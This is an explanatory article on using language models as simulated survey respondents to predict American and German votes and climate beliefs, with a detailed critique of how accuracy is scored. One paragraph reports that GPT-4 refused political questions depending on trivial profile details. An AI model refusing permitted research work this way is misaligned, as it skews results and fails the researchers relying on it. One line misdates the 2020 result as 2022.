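# How accurately language models predict partisan voting and beliefs about climate change

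## How a language model is asked to answer as a voter, and how its answers are scored

Researchers give a language model a profile, which describes a person by traits such as age, race, education, party and ideology, and instruct it to answer survey questions as that person would. The model's answers make up one simulated respondent. A few thousand simulated respondents form a silicon sample, also called a synthetic sample, which researchers can tabulate like a poll.

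Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They took thousands of real participants in American surveys, wrote a short profile of each, and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answer the same questions those people had answered. The method is attractive because fewer people now respond to polls, which makes it expensive to reach enough of them, especially in small groups, while a model can produce a thousand interviews in an afternoon. Start-ups have raised millions of dollars to sell synthetic market surveys (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*). Whether the answers resemble those of real people depends a good deal on how one measures resemblance.

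### What a language model does with a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In symbols, it is a distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) over the next token given all the tokens before it. Argyle and colleagues give the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To produce a longer text, the software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. Since the pick involves chance, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

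This is why a profile can change a model's answer. If the opening text describes a churchgoing Texan who is a strong Republican, "I voted for" has different likely endings than it would after a description of a liberal from Oregon. Argyle and colleagues argue that a model therefore has many political slants rather than one, and that the opening text determines which one appears. They use the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely the resulting patterns match those in real groups. A model could have high fidelity for American presidential votes and low fidelity for another topic, so researchers have to check each topic and group separately.

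*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to match the statistics of trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. The chatbots most people know have also gone through a second phase, which starts with instruction tuning. Developers train the base model on many pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it learns to follow the instructions in a prompt instead of merely continuing the text. They usually then add preference training, in which evaluators compare several responses and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer.

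A tuned model is much better at following an instruction such as "answer as this person", and it takes on a persona more readily. But its answers vary less from one run to the next, and the probabilities it gives to possible next words match the training text less closely. It may also refuse to answer. Lyman and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4's refusals on political topics depended on details of the profile as trivial as which sports team the person supports. If a model refuses more often for some kinds of people than for others, the remaining sample is skewed.

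Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, measured the trade-off by testing 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people split. They attributed this to two opposing effects, a gain from following instructions and a loss from less varied answers. Many climate questions split the American public roughly evenly, so the loss ought to matter here, though liberal Democrats mostly agree on the same questions.

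### From a profile to a prompt

The text a researcher gives the model is the prompt. For their study of votes, Argyle and colleagues drew on up to ten facts about each survey participant: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person talks about politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. A template turned each fact into a short first-person phrase. If the participant had skipped a question, the template left that phrase out. For an invented person, a prompt in this style might read:

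> I am 52 years old. I am a woman. Racially, I am white. Ideologically, I am moderate. Politically, I am a weak Republican. I live in Ohio. In 2016, I voted for

The text stops at the point where the model's next word would be its vote. Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of words that indicate Donald Trump ("Trump", "Donald", "Republican", "conservative", in every spelling), did the same for Hillary Clinton, and ignored all other words. They counted a probability above 0.50 for Trump as a Republican vote. Other methods, such as letting the model write a reply or asking it for percentages, can give different results.

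The cut at 0.50 discards the size of each probability. If a hundred people share the same profile and the model gives each of them a 70% chance of voting Republican, the forecast is 70 Republican votes before the cut and 100 after it.

With an instruction-tuned model, researchers generally address the persona directly. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024) summarises a study by Lee and colleagues in which one prompt began "You are a Black female aged between 30-44" and ended by asking whether global warming is happening. An invented prompt with somewhat more in the profile:

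> You are a white man in your late forties with a high school diploma. You are a Republican and your political views are moderate. You rarely talk about global warming with your family or friends. Is global warming happening? Reply yes, no or don't know.

The sentence about talking with family is an issue covariate, meaning a related attitude or behaviour that the researcher adds to the profile. Lee and colleagues used three kinds: how important the person considers global warming, how often they discuss it, and whether they know that scientists agree about it. These covariates make the task much easier because the model can infer a climate belief from other climate attitudes, rather than from age, race or party alone. However, someone must first have run a climate survey to collect this information.

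Where the profiles come from matters as well. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model with no profile to go on would reflect the wrong mixture of people. Argyle and colleagues get around this by splitting the problem in two. If V is the vote and B the background of a person, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The share of each background in the population, P(B), comes from a representative survey. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background. Because the survey sets the mix of people, a silicon sample built this way has the right number of Republicans, women and pensioners, so errors in its total come mainly from the model's answers.

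Even when a model's total is right, its answers for particular groups may be wrong. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, set a stricter condition that they call structural consistency. It requires the proportions to be right for men and for women, then for young men and old men, and so on down to very specific combinations. Accuracy at one level doesn't guarantee accuracy at the level below, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are combined.

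### Parties, ideologies and the surveys used as benchmarks

Party identification is the party a person says they belong to or lean toward. The American National Election Studies, the long-running academic survey that Argyle and colleagues used, measures it in seven steps: strong Democrat, not very strong Democrat, independent but closer to the Democrats, independent, and the same three steps on the Republican side. A weak Republican can vote for a Democrat and still identify as a Republican, so party identification is not the same as a vote. Ideology is where people place themselves between very liberal and very conservative. In the United States, party identification and ideology overlap heavily but not completely, so there are enough moderate Republicans and conservative Democrats to study.

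A topline is the result for everyone in the survey. A subgroup estimate is the result for one group within it, such as Republicans or Black conservatives.

Most of the American evidence rests on three surveys. The American National Election Studies interviews people around presidential elections and records which candidate they say they voted for, so "real votes" in this literature are usually self-reported. The Cooperative Election Study is much larger. Shor and colleagues compared the more than 17,000 respondents in its 2021 wave with simulated respondents on 30 policy questions. The benchmark for climate beliefs is a national survey with trends since 2008, which the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication runs jointly with George Mason University's climate communication center. The survey's latest report, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), covers 1,068 adults surveyed in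 April.

None of these measures public opinion exactly. Among the registered voters in the April climate survey, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication put the margin of error at 3 percentage points for the whole group, 5 for Republicans, and 9 for the 123 liberal and moderate Republicans. A simulation that differs from the survey by 6 points for that last group may still be correct.

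A simulation's score can also depend on how "don't know" answers are treated. In the same survey, 68% of adults said that global warming is happening, 16% said it is not, and 16% did not know. After the undecided gave their best guess in a follow-up question, the share saying yes rose to 78%. A simulation in which 78% say yes and nearly everyone else says no would therefore match the second result exactly but be 10 points too high against the first.

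### How far apart the parties are on global warming

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports on a March survey of 3,524 adults. In the survey, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The gap between the parties was 54 points, and it has been at least 46 in every survey Pew has run since 2016.

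Views also differed within each party. Among Democrats, 87% of liberals held this view, compared with 66% of moderates and conservatives. Among Republicans, 31% of moderates and liberals held it, compared with 14% of conservatives. Republicans who did not blame human activity were also divided. Those who pointed to natural patterns made up 37% of all Republicans, and most of the others said that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure.

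A good simulation has to let the effects of age and education on climate beliefs vary by party. About four in ten Republicans under 30 said warming is mostly human-caused, compared with 8% of those 65 and older, while age made no difference among Democrats. Education mattered only for Democrats, with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree holding this view, compared with 63% of those with a high school diploma or less. About one in five Republicans held it at every level of education.

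Questions about policy give another picture again. The April climate survey reports support among registered voters in four groups:

| Position | Liberal Democrats | Moderate and conservative Democrats | Liberal and moderate Republicans | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant | 94% | 91% | 73% | 56% |
| Move the economy to 100% clean energy by 2050 | 93% | 86% | 55% | 31% |
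| Make global warming a high or very high government priority | 84% | 70% | 36% | 11% |
| Drill for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge | 7% | 23% | 35% | 59% |

Most conservative Republicans favour regulating carbon dioxide. A simulation in which Republicans oppose climate policy by default would therefore exaggerate the party's opposition on some questions and reverse the majority view on others. The clean energy question divides Republicans by 24 points and Democrats by only 7.

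### The measures, and what each can hide

Percent correct, or individual accuracy, is the share of simulated respondents whose answer matches that of the real person behind the profile. It is the easiest measure to understand and to inflate. When 90% of people give the same answer, a program that always gives that answer is 90% correct without using any information about individuals.

The proportionate reduction in error, PRE, corrects for this:

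PRE = (E1 − E2) / E1

Here E1 is the number of errors one would make by guessing the majority answer for everyone, and E2 is the number the model makes. A score of 1 means the model made no errors, 0 means it did no better than the majority guess, and a negative score means it did worse. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, one of the better models that Shor and colleagues tested, got 72.1% of answers right with a PRE of 0.346. These figures imply that the majority guess would have been right about 57% of the time, and that the model made about a third fewer errors than that guess.

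PRE can give an accurate model a low score when almost everyone agrees. If 97 of 100 people support a measure, E1 is only 3, and a model that makes 6 mistakes scores −1 despite being 94% correct. PRE also depends on whose majority is used as the baseline. When the parties disagree, the majority of the whole public is an easy baseline to beat, because a model can do it just by knowing each person's party.

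Both of these measures apply to individuals. Pollsters care more about percentages for groups, and for those the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the simulated and real percentages on each question (or in each group). Because it ignores the direction of each gap, it doesn't show whether a model leans left, leans right or errs in both directions. An average can also hide large errors on single questions. In tests by Shor and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters had a median error of 6.5 points and a mean error of 10.5 across the 30 policy questions, but it was off by 48 points on its worst question.

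Root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, gives large errors more weight. Five errors of 6 points each give a mean absolute error of 6 and a root-mean-square error of 6. Four errors of 2 points and one of 22 also have a mean absolute error of 6, but their root-mean-square error is 10. A single unusual question can therefore dominate the score. Like mean absolute error, root-mean-square error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

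Correlation measures whether simulated and real answers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, but not whether the levels are right. A simulation that puts support 15 points too high on every question has a perfect correlation with the truth, and so does one that doubles every difference between groups. Correlation is also unreliable when answers hardly vary. Argyle and colleagues had this problem with groups whose members nearly all vote the same way. Among liberals in 2016, GPT-3's answer matched the reported vote 95% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa, a related measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. They sensibly reported plain agreement as well.

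The macro-averaged F1 score is meant for questions that most people answer the same way. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (of the people the model put in this category, the share who belong there) and recall (of the people who belong there, the share the model found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The macro average then gives every answer category equal weight. A program that always picks an answer given by 90% of people, on a question with two possible answers, gets an F1 of 0.95 for that answer and 0 for the other. Its macro average is therefore 0.47, which reflects its performance better than its 90% accuracy does. But because the categories have equal weight, errors on a handful of people who said "don't know" can lower the score as much as errors on hundreds who said "no". Mistaking "very worried" for "somewhat worried" also counts as much as mistaking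 it for "not at all worried".

Hu and colleagues score whole distributions of answers instead. They measure how far the model's percentages are from the real ones and compare that with how far off an even split across the options would be. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the even split. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Like PRE, the score depends on how hard its baseline is to beat, and a model can match the whole population and still be wrong about groups within it.

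The remaining two measures deal with partisans directly. The variance ratio is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the real ones. Within a party, a ratio below 1 means that the simulated supporters are too much alike. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. Because 30% support and 70% support have the same variance, a simulation can put a party on the wrong side of an issue and still have a perfect ratio. The party gap is the difference between the average answers of the two parties' supporters. It stays the same if both parties are 20 points too favourable, and a gap that is too wide does not by itself show which party the model has misjudged.

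### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 Republicans and 70 of 100 Democrats support a climate rule. A simulation uses only party and has every Republican oppose the rule and every Democrat support it.

The simulation looks good on all three measures. It matches the topline exactly, since half of the real people and half of the simulated ones support the rule. Its individual accuracy is 70%, because it is right about the 70 Republicans who oppose the rule and the 70 Democrats who support it. Guessing one answer for everybody would produce 100 errors and the simulation makes 60, so PRE is (100 − 60) / 100 = 0.4.

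The simulation is inaccurate within each party. It puts Republican support at 0% instead of 30% and Democratic support at 100% instead of 70%, so each party is off by 30 points and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 100. Among Republicans, the simulation makes 30 errors, the same number as guessing "oppose" for everyone, so its PRE within the party is zero. The same is true for Democrats, because the simulated answers vary only by party. The variance ratio is 1 for the public as a whole, since the real and simulated answers both split evenly, but 0 within each party.

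A simulation can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, a rival simulation might give each Republican a 30% chance of supporting the rule and each Democrat a 70% chance. On average, it gets every group percentage right. But it picks the supporters within each party at random, so its answer for each person is correct with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

| Measure | Everyone follows the party | Random answers at the true party rates (on average) |
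|---|---|---|
| Error in the topline | 0 points | 0 points |
| Error within each party | 30 points | 0 points |
| Party gap (really 40 points) | 100 points | 40 points |
| Variance ratio within each party | 0 | 1 |
| Individual accuracy | 70% | 58% |
| Macro-averaged F1, all 200 people | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| PRE, all 200 people | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| PRE within each party | 0 | −0.40 |

A model that always gives a group's majority answer scores better on every measure of individuals, while a model that reproduces the group's actual split scores better on every measure of the groups where the two differ. Li and colleagues prove that the first result does not depend on the particular numbers. If a share p of a group holds a view and the model gives that view with probability q, the chance of a match is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Its slope in q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half, so always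 giving the majority answer matches the most individuals, however large the minority.

A simulation that uses only party can be right at most 70% of the time in this example. To do better, a simulation must distinguish between people in the same party, for example by using the fact that a 25-year-old Republican is more likely to support the rule than a 70-year-old one. That would raise the PRE within each party above zero, which neither of these two simulations does.

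## Predicting American votes when party and ideology are known

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They used the profiles ending in "I voted for" and compared GPT-3's answers with the votes reported by people in the American National Election Studies who had chosen one of the two main candidates. The 2020 profiles left out people's states and their feelings about the flag because the survey had not yet released that information.

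GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could include the results of the first two elections and years of commentary on who had voted for whom. Only the 2020 election was an out-of-sample test, meaning that its outcome could not have been in the training text. That test was fairly easy, because Donald Trump had already been president for almost three years when the text ended and most Americans vote for the same party each time.

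| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share among survey participants | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share according to GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Votes matched, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Votes matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes matched, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

In every group that Argyle and colleagues looked at except pure independents, who lean toward neither party, all the measures of agreement were above 0.65, and most were near 0.8 or 0.9.

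The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the simulated voters' leanings track the real ones, assuming that each vote reflects a hidden leaning that runs from very Democratic to very Republican. A correlation of 0.94 makes the match sound closer than it is. When both sets of votes split evenly, a correlation of r implies that the simulated and real votes agree in a share 1 − arccos(r)/π of cases. For r = 0.94 that is 89%, so GPT-3 was wrong about one voter in nine.

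GPT-3 matched more individual votes in 2020 than in the earlier years, but its estimate of the overall vote was less accurate. It put Trump's share 6 points too high, which cut Joe Biden's lead among the survey's participants from about 18 points to about 6. GPT-3's estimate was close to Trump's share of the national two-party vote, just under 48%, but this isn't evidence of accuracy because the profiles described the participants, who were more Democratic than the country.

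### Algorithmic fidelity

Votes were only one test of algorithmic fidelity, the match between a model's patterns of answers and those of real groups. Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones (the "social science Turing test"), and should be able to infer from a text what kind of person the profile described (backward continuity). The text should follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content (forward continuity). The answers should show the same links between opinions, background and behaviour as human data (pattern correspondence).

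The vote test addresses the last two criteria. To test the first two, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list words describing Democrats and Republicans, as real survey participants had done, and paid 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

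A third study tested pattern correspondence, meaning whether GPT-3 could reproduce the associations between people's answers, on twelve questions from the 2016 survey. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven of the questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then compared how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated in the real and simulated data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.026. This is a good result, but it was easier to achieve than it looks because one answer in every simulated pair came from the real person.

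They set no numerical threshold for any of the criteria and asked instead for repeated evidence across datasets, measures and groups. That is reasonable for a first study, but it doesn't define when a model fails. A high match rate can also look like strong evidence when a much simpler method would have done as well.

### How far party alone gets you

The simplest rival is a rule that everyone votes for their own party's candidate. According to the polling firm YouGov, 94% of Democrats voted for Biden in 2020 and 94% of Republicans voted for Trump. In 2016 the figures were 92% and 91%. The rule has nothing to say about independents, so suppose it tosses a coin for them. If independents are a share s of all voters, the rule is right this often in 2020:

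accuracy = 0.94 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s

The rule's accuracy depends on who counts as an independent. In Edison Research's 2020 exit poll, as reported by Deccan Herald, 26% of voters were independents, which gives the rule an accuracy of 83%. However, most of these independents lean toward one of the parties, and GPT-3's profiles included the lean. YouGov found that 93% of independents who lean Republican voted for Trump in 2020, so the rule can treat them as Republicans. If Democratic leaners were about as loyal, the rule needs a coin toss only for independents who lean toward neither party.

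In a separate analysis, YouGov put people with no party and no lean at about 20% of the public today, up from just over 10% two decades ago. They vote less than other people, so it seems plausible that they make up between 10% and 20% of voters. If so, the rule is right between 85% and 90% of the time, a range that includes GPT-3's 89%.

GPT-3's PRE, the share of a baseline's errors that it removes, depends heavily on the baseline. Guessing that all the 2020 participants voted for Biden would have produced 41 errors per 100 people. GPT-3 made 11, for a PRE of about 0.73. Against the own-party rule, its PRE is between −0.06 and 0.26.

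The comparison is rough because the loyalty figures and the GPT-3 results come from different analyses. YouGov's percentages also count a third-party vote as disloyal, while Argyle and colleagues excluded third-party voters. Excluding them from YouGov's figures too would make the rule slightly more accurate.

Comparing the results by group supports the same conclusion. In 2020, 97% of strong Republicans voted for Trump, and GPT-3 was right about 97% of strong partisans. Pure independents favoured Trump over Biden by 53% to 39%, so guessing "Trump" for all of them would have been right for about 58% of those who chose one of the two. GPT-3 was right for 53%. In 2016 the same guess would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3. However, nobody could be sure before the election which candidate most pure independents would choose, and those in the academic survey may have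 split differently.

The 2022 result is still not trivial. GPT-3 learned from ordinary text that Republicans vote for Republicans, without being fitted to survey data or given that rule, and it applied the pattern to an election that wasn't in its training data. But for a pollster who already knows each person's party, the model added little or nothing to the forecast of that person's vote.

Exit polls also show that the baseline can change even when voters change little. In 2024, according to Good Morning America, 34% of voters called themselves Republicans, 32% Democrats and 34% independents. If partisans were as loyal as in 2020, the accuracy of the version of the rule that ignores leaners would fall from 83% to 79%. Researchers who report a model's accuracy on votes should therefore also report how they measured party and how accurate predictions from party alone would have been for the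 same people.

Few other survey questions are as closely tied to party as presidential vote. In the climate study mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues found that the same profiles were enough for models to reproduce presidential votes but not opinions about global warming.

### Removing party and ideology from the profile

Another way to find out which facts a model relies on is to remove some from the profiles it is given. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) did this in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The profiles had eight facts: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and whether the person discusses politics. The model answered ten opinion questions from the 2020 election study, on subjects including gun regulation, refugees, gay marriage and climate change, but was not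 asked how people voted.

Chapala and colleagues compared the simulated and real answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average was 0.090 with the full profile, 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology or party, and 0.265 with no profile. Removing ideology alone made little difference because party carries much of the same information. Removing both eliminated slightly more than half of the full profile's improvement over no profile.

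Chapala and colleagues then asked which facts made simulated groups resemble the right real groups. For example, if the model uses party well, simulated strong Democrats should be closer to real strong Democrats than to real members of the other party groups. They call the difference between those two distances, averaged over groups and questions, the conditioning gain. If the simulated groups matched the real ones perfectly, the gain would equal the average distance between the real groups.

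| Fact in the profile | Distance between the real groups | Conditioning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Party | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Church attendance | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Discusses politics | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Race | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Interest in politics | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Age | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Only ideology and party had a substantial gain, partly because Americans' opinions on these questions differ far more by ideology and party than by age or gender. But the model also recovered almost none of the differences that did exist by race, age and church attendance.

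The zero for race calls for caution because Chapala and colleagues drew each fact in a profile independently. Their simulated Black respondents had the same mix of parties and ideologies as everyone else, but real Black Americans are much more Democratic than the public as a whole. The profiles therefore left out some of the real difference between racial groups.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used language models to predict votes from profiles that each described one real person. The profiles gave ideology, race, gender, age, education and attention to politics, but not party. Like Argyle and colleagues, they studied the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections and counted only people who voted for one of the two main candidates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 82% of votes in 2012, 83% in 2016 and 85% in 2020. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller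 model from Meta, correctly predicted 79%, 82% and 85%.

Claude, a far more capable model than GPT-3, did three or four points worse without party than GPT-3 had done with it. The two studies didn't use exactly the same participants or profiles, but the information in the profile seems to matter more than the quality of the model. Still, a model appears to keep most of its accuracy without party if it has ideology and a few demographic facts, at least for people who can place themselves on an ideological scale.

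When Qi and colleagues removed race from the 2020 profiles in this test, Claude's overall accuracy fell by only half a point, but its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the actual figure to 18.5 points too low. A Black voter who calls herself moderate or conservative is much more likely to vote Democratic than a white voter who says the same, and without party in the profile, race was the main clue.

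Gender had the opposite effect. With gender included, Claude made the 2020 gap between men's and women's votes more than three times too wide, mostly because it underestimated men's support for Biden by 10.6 points. When a profile stated only gender, Claude chose one candidate for men and the other for women in all twenty repetitions. Removing gender from the full profile reduced the larger of the two gender errors from 10.7 points to 6.2 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The match rate alone would not have revealed the damage from removing race or the benefit from removing gender.

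### What newer tests have added

The number of papers on silicon samples has grown quickly, but *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) points out that hardly any try to predict vote choice. Those that do often reuse the same elections. *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (2024), for example, used the 2016 and 2020 election studies again. High accuracy on the 2020 vote was modest evidence that GPT-3 could predict an election, but it is not evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can, because current models are trained on data from after these elections. Forecasts made before the votes were counted, like those for the 2026 midterms, avoid this problem.

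A simulation might get the vote right, and the percentages on every other question, while combining the answers in ways that no real person does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this on 100 questions from the 2024 election study, with party and ideology among the facts available for the profiles. They grouped real people who shared up to eight facts and generated 100 simulated respondents for each group. For every real person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They then took the distance to that nearest match for the people who were hardest to match, and divided it by the same distance calculated among the real people.

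A score of 1 means the simulated respondents cover the real group as well as a second sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse. Six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer independently at random from the group's real percentages scored 1.25. A second program that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.09. Both programs had access to the real answers and the language models did not, so the comparison favors the programs. Strikingly, though, the models did worse than the first program, whose simulated people have no consistent views. Larger models and other settings sometimes came close to the first program or beat it, but none beat the second.

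This weakens the case for pattern correspondence that Argyle and colleagues made from their third study. Kumagae and Kaneko found that, on a standard summary of correlations, the program with unconnected answers scored about as well as one half of the real sample does when compared with the other half. The average difference in associations can therefore be small even when the simulated people don't resemble any real person.

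### Defectors, independents and non-voters

A high match rate is good evidence that a model can predict how typical partisans vote. A model told that someone is a strong Republican or a strong Democrat will nearly always name the right candidate. But a high match rate is very little evidence that the model can predict the votes of defectors, people who vote against their own party.

YouGov's figures for 2020 show that 87% of "not very strong" Republicans voted for Trump. A model that predicts "Trump" for all of them is right about 87 in every 100 but identifies none of the 13 who defected. A hypothetical second model that labels 15 of the 100 as defectors, 7 of them correctly, would also be right about 79 loyal voters, for a total of 86. Its match rate would be lower even though it identifies more than half the defectors, which is what a campaign would most like to know.

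Repeating the question doesn't help a model identify defectors. When Qi and colleagues asked Claude for each person's vote five times, it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people. It would therefore nearly always predict the same vote for everyone with an identical profile, however they actually split. To show that a model can identify defectors, a study would have to report its accuracy separately for partisans who stayed loyal and those who didn't, because those figures can't be worked out from an overall match rate.

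A small number of voters who switch parties can decide an election. Pew Research Center found that most voters stick with the same party from one election to the next, but that the popular vote still swung by about 6 points between 2020 and 2024. According to ABC 17 News's report on the Pew study, Trump won about 5% of Biden's 2020 voters, and Kamala Harris won about 3% of Trump's. Predicting that everyone would vote as they did in 2020 would have been right for about 19 of every 20 people who voted in both elections, but wrong for everyone who switched.

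Pure independents are harder to predict because their profiles give the model little information about how they will vote. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, since they tend to be torn between the parties and to know and care less about politics. Scoring only two-party votes hides part of the difficulty because it leaves out the 22% of pure independents who voted for a third-party candidate in 2016.

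These tests leave out people who don't vote. A prompt that ends "In 2020, I voted for" assumes that the person voted. Turnout accounted for much of the change between 2020 and 2024. ABC 17 News reported that 15% of Biden's 2020 voters and 11% of Trump's didn't vote in 2024, about three times as many as switched sides. WUWF (2025), also reporting on Pew's survey, put 2024 turnout at about 64% of eligible voters. Those who didn't vote said they would have chosen Trump over Harris by 44% to 40%, whereas non-voters in 2016 and 2020 had preferred the Democrat. A simulation that assumed the older pattern still held would put the wrong candidate ahead among non-voters, but its match rate among voters would not change.

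## Predicting votes in countries with many parties

The high match rates in American studies come from elections with two serious candidates. Most democracies offer voters more choices, and the same method gave much weaker results in Germany and across the European Union. One possible reason is that training data contain less text about politics in these countries. Another is that voters there have looser ties to parties, so a person's profile is less useful for predicting their vote.

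### Why a two-party vote is a favourable case

A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and one time in six with six parties. Predicting the most popular option for everyone is more accurate, but its accuracy also falls as the number of parties grows. This method would have been right for about 59% of the 2020 participants that Argyle and colleagues studied. In a survey taken after Germany's 2017 election, it would have been right for only 27%, the share who chose the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU).

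A voter's profile also leaves more parties to choose from. An American on the left has one major party to vote for, while a German on the left has the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left party. A German on the right can choose between the CDU/CSU, the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP) and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). More than half of the people in the German survey placed themselves in the middle of the left-right scale, which narrows the choice even less.

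Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, add that proportional representation and minimum thresholds encourage people to vote strategically. Such voters may decide late, after looking at the polls, and few of them explain their reasoning online. Training text also favors English. By an estimate the paper cites, more than half of internet content is in English and less than 5% is in German. Von der Heyde and colleagues suspect that where a model lacks German data, it may apply American political divisions instead.

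Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, varied the number of options within one country. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the ideology and demographics of Americans in the World Values Survey, but not their party. The model matched 66% of answers when the only options were Democrat and Republican. It matched 29% when the options also included another party and a combined category for not voting or not answering. Both tests were about the United States, so a lack of training data on the country can't explain the drop. However, the second test also included people with no clear preference, who are hard to predict however many options there are.

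### The 2017 German election

Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz built profiles of 1,905 people who had told the German Longitudinal Election Study whether and how they voted in 2017. The profiles included age, gender, education, income, employment, religiosity, residence in East or West Germany, left-right position, party identification and its strength, and views on immigration and income inequality. The prompts were in German and ended by asking whether the person had voted and for which party. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered five times for each person. Its training data ran to 2021, so it could have included the election result and years of analysis of it.

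On average, only 46% of GPT-3.5's answers matched the reported vote. A regression that von der Heyde and colleagues fitted to the same people's profiles and votes reached 62%. The regression had an advantage because it had been fitted to the votes it was predicting. Still, its score shows that the profiles contained useful information that GPT-3.5 did not turn into correct predictions.

The table gives the F1 score for each choice. The last column gives the share of each party's voters who identify with that party, calculated from the paper's cross-table of party identification and vote.

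| Reported vote | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression | Voters who identify with the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 0.62 | 0.73 | 76% |
| SPD | 0.52 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Greens | 0.52 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Left | 0.45 | 0.64 | 59% |
| AfD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 41% |
| FDP | 0.34 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Did not vote | 0.25 | 0.35 | – |

GPT-3.5 did best on parties whose voters mostly identify with them, because it relied heavily on party identification. It underestimated the FDP and the AfD, which got most of their votes from people who didn't identify with them. It overestimated the shares of the Greens, the Left and non-voters, and got those of the CDU/CSU and the SPD about right. The gap for non-voters (16.5% simulated, 11% in the survey) may be partly due to the survey, because election surveys tend to include too few non-voters.

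German partisans are also less loyal than American ones. Depending on the party, between 67% and 77% of people who identified with a main German party voted for it, whereas about 94% of American partisans backed their party's candidate in 2020. Some of the German partisans didn't vote. Among those who did, roughly three-quarters chose their own party, except that about 94% of AfD identifiers chose theirs. Another 22% of the sample identified with no party.

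Even so, a rule that everyone votes for their own party would have been right for about 55% of the sample, assuming it was wrong for everyone without a party. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than that, while GPT-3 had roughly equalled the party rule in the United States. Some of the shortfall may be due to how the researchers converted the model's output into a predicted vote. Argyle and colleagues counted whichever candidate was more probable, while the German study had the model draw its words at random from its probabilities, which predicts fewer individual votes correctly.

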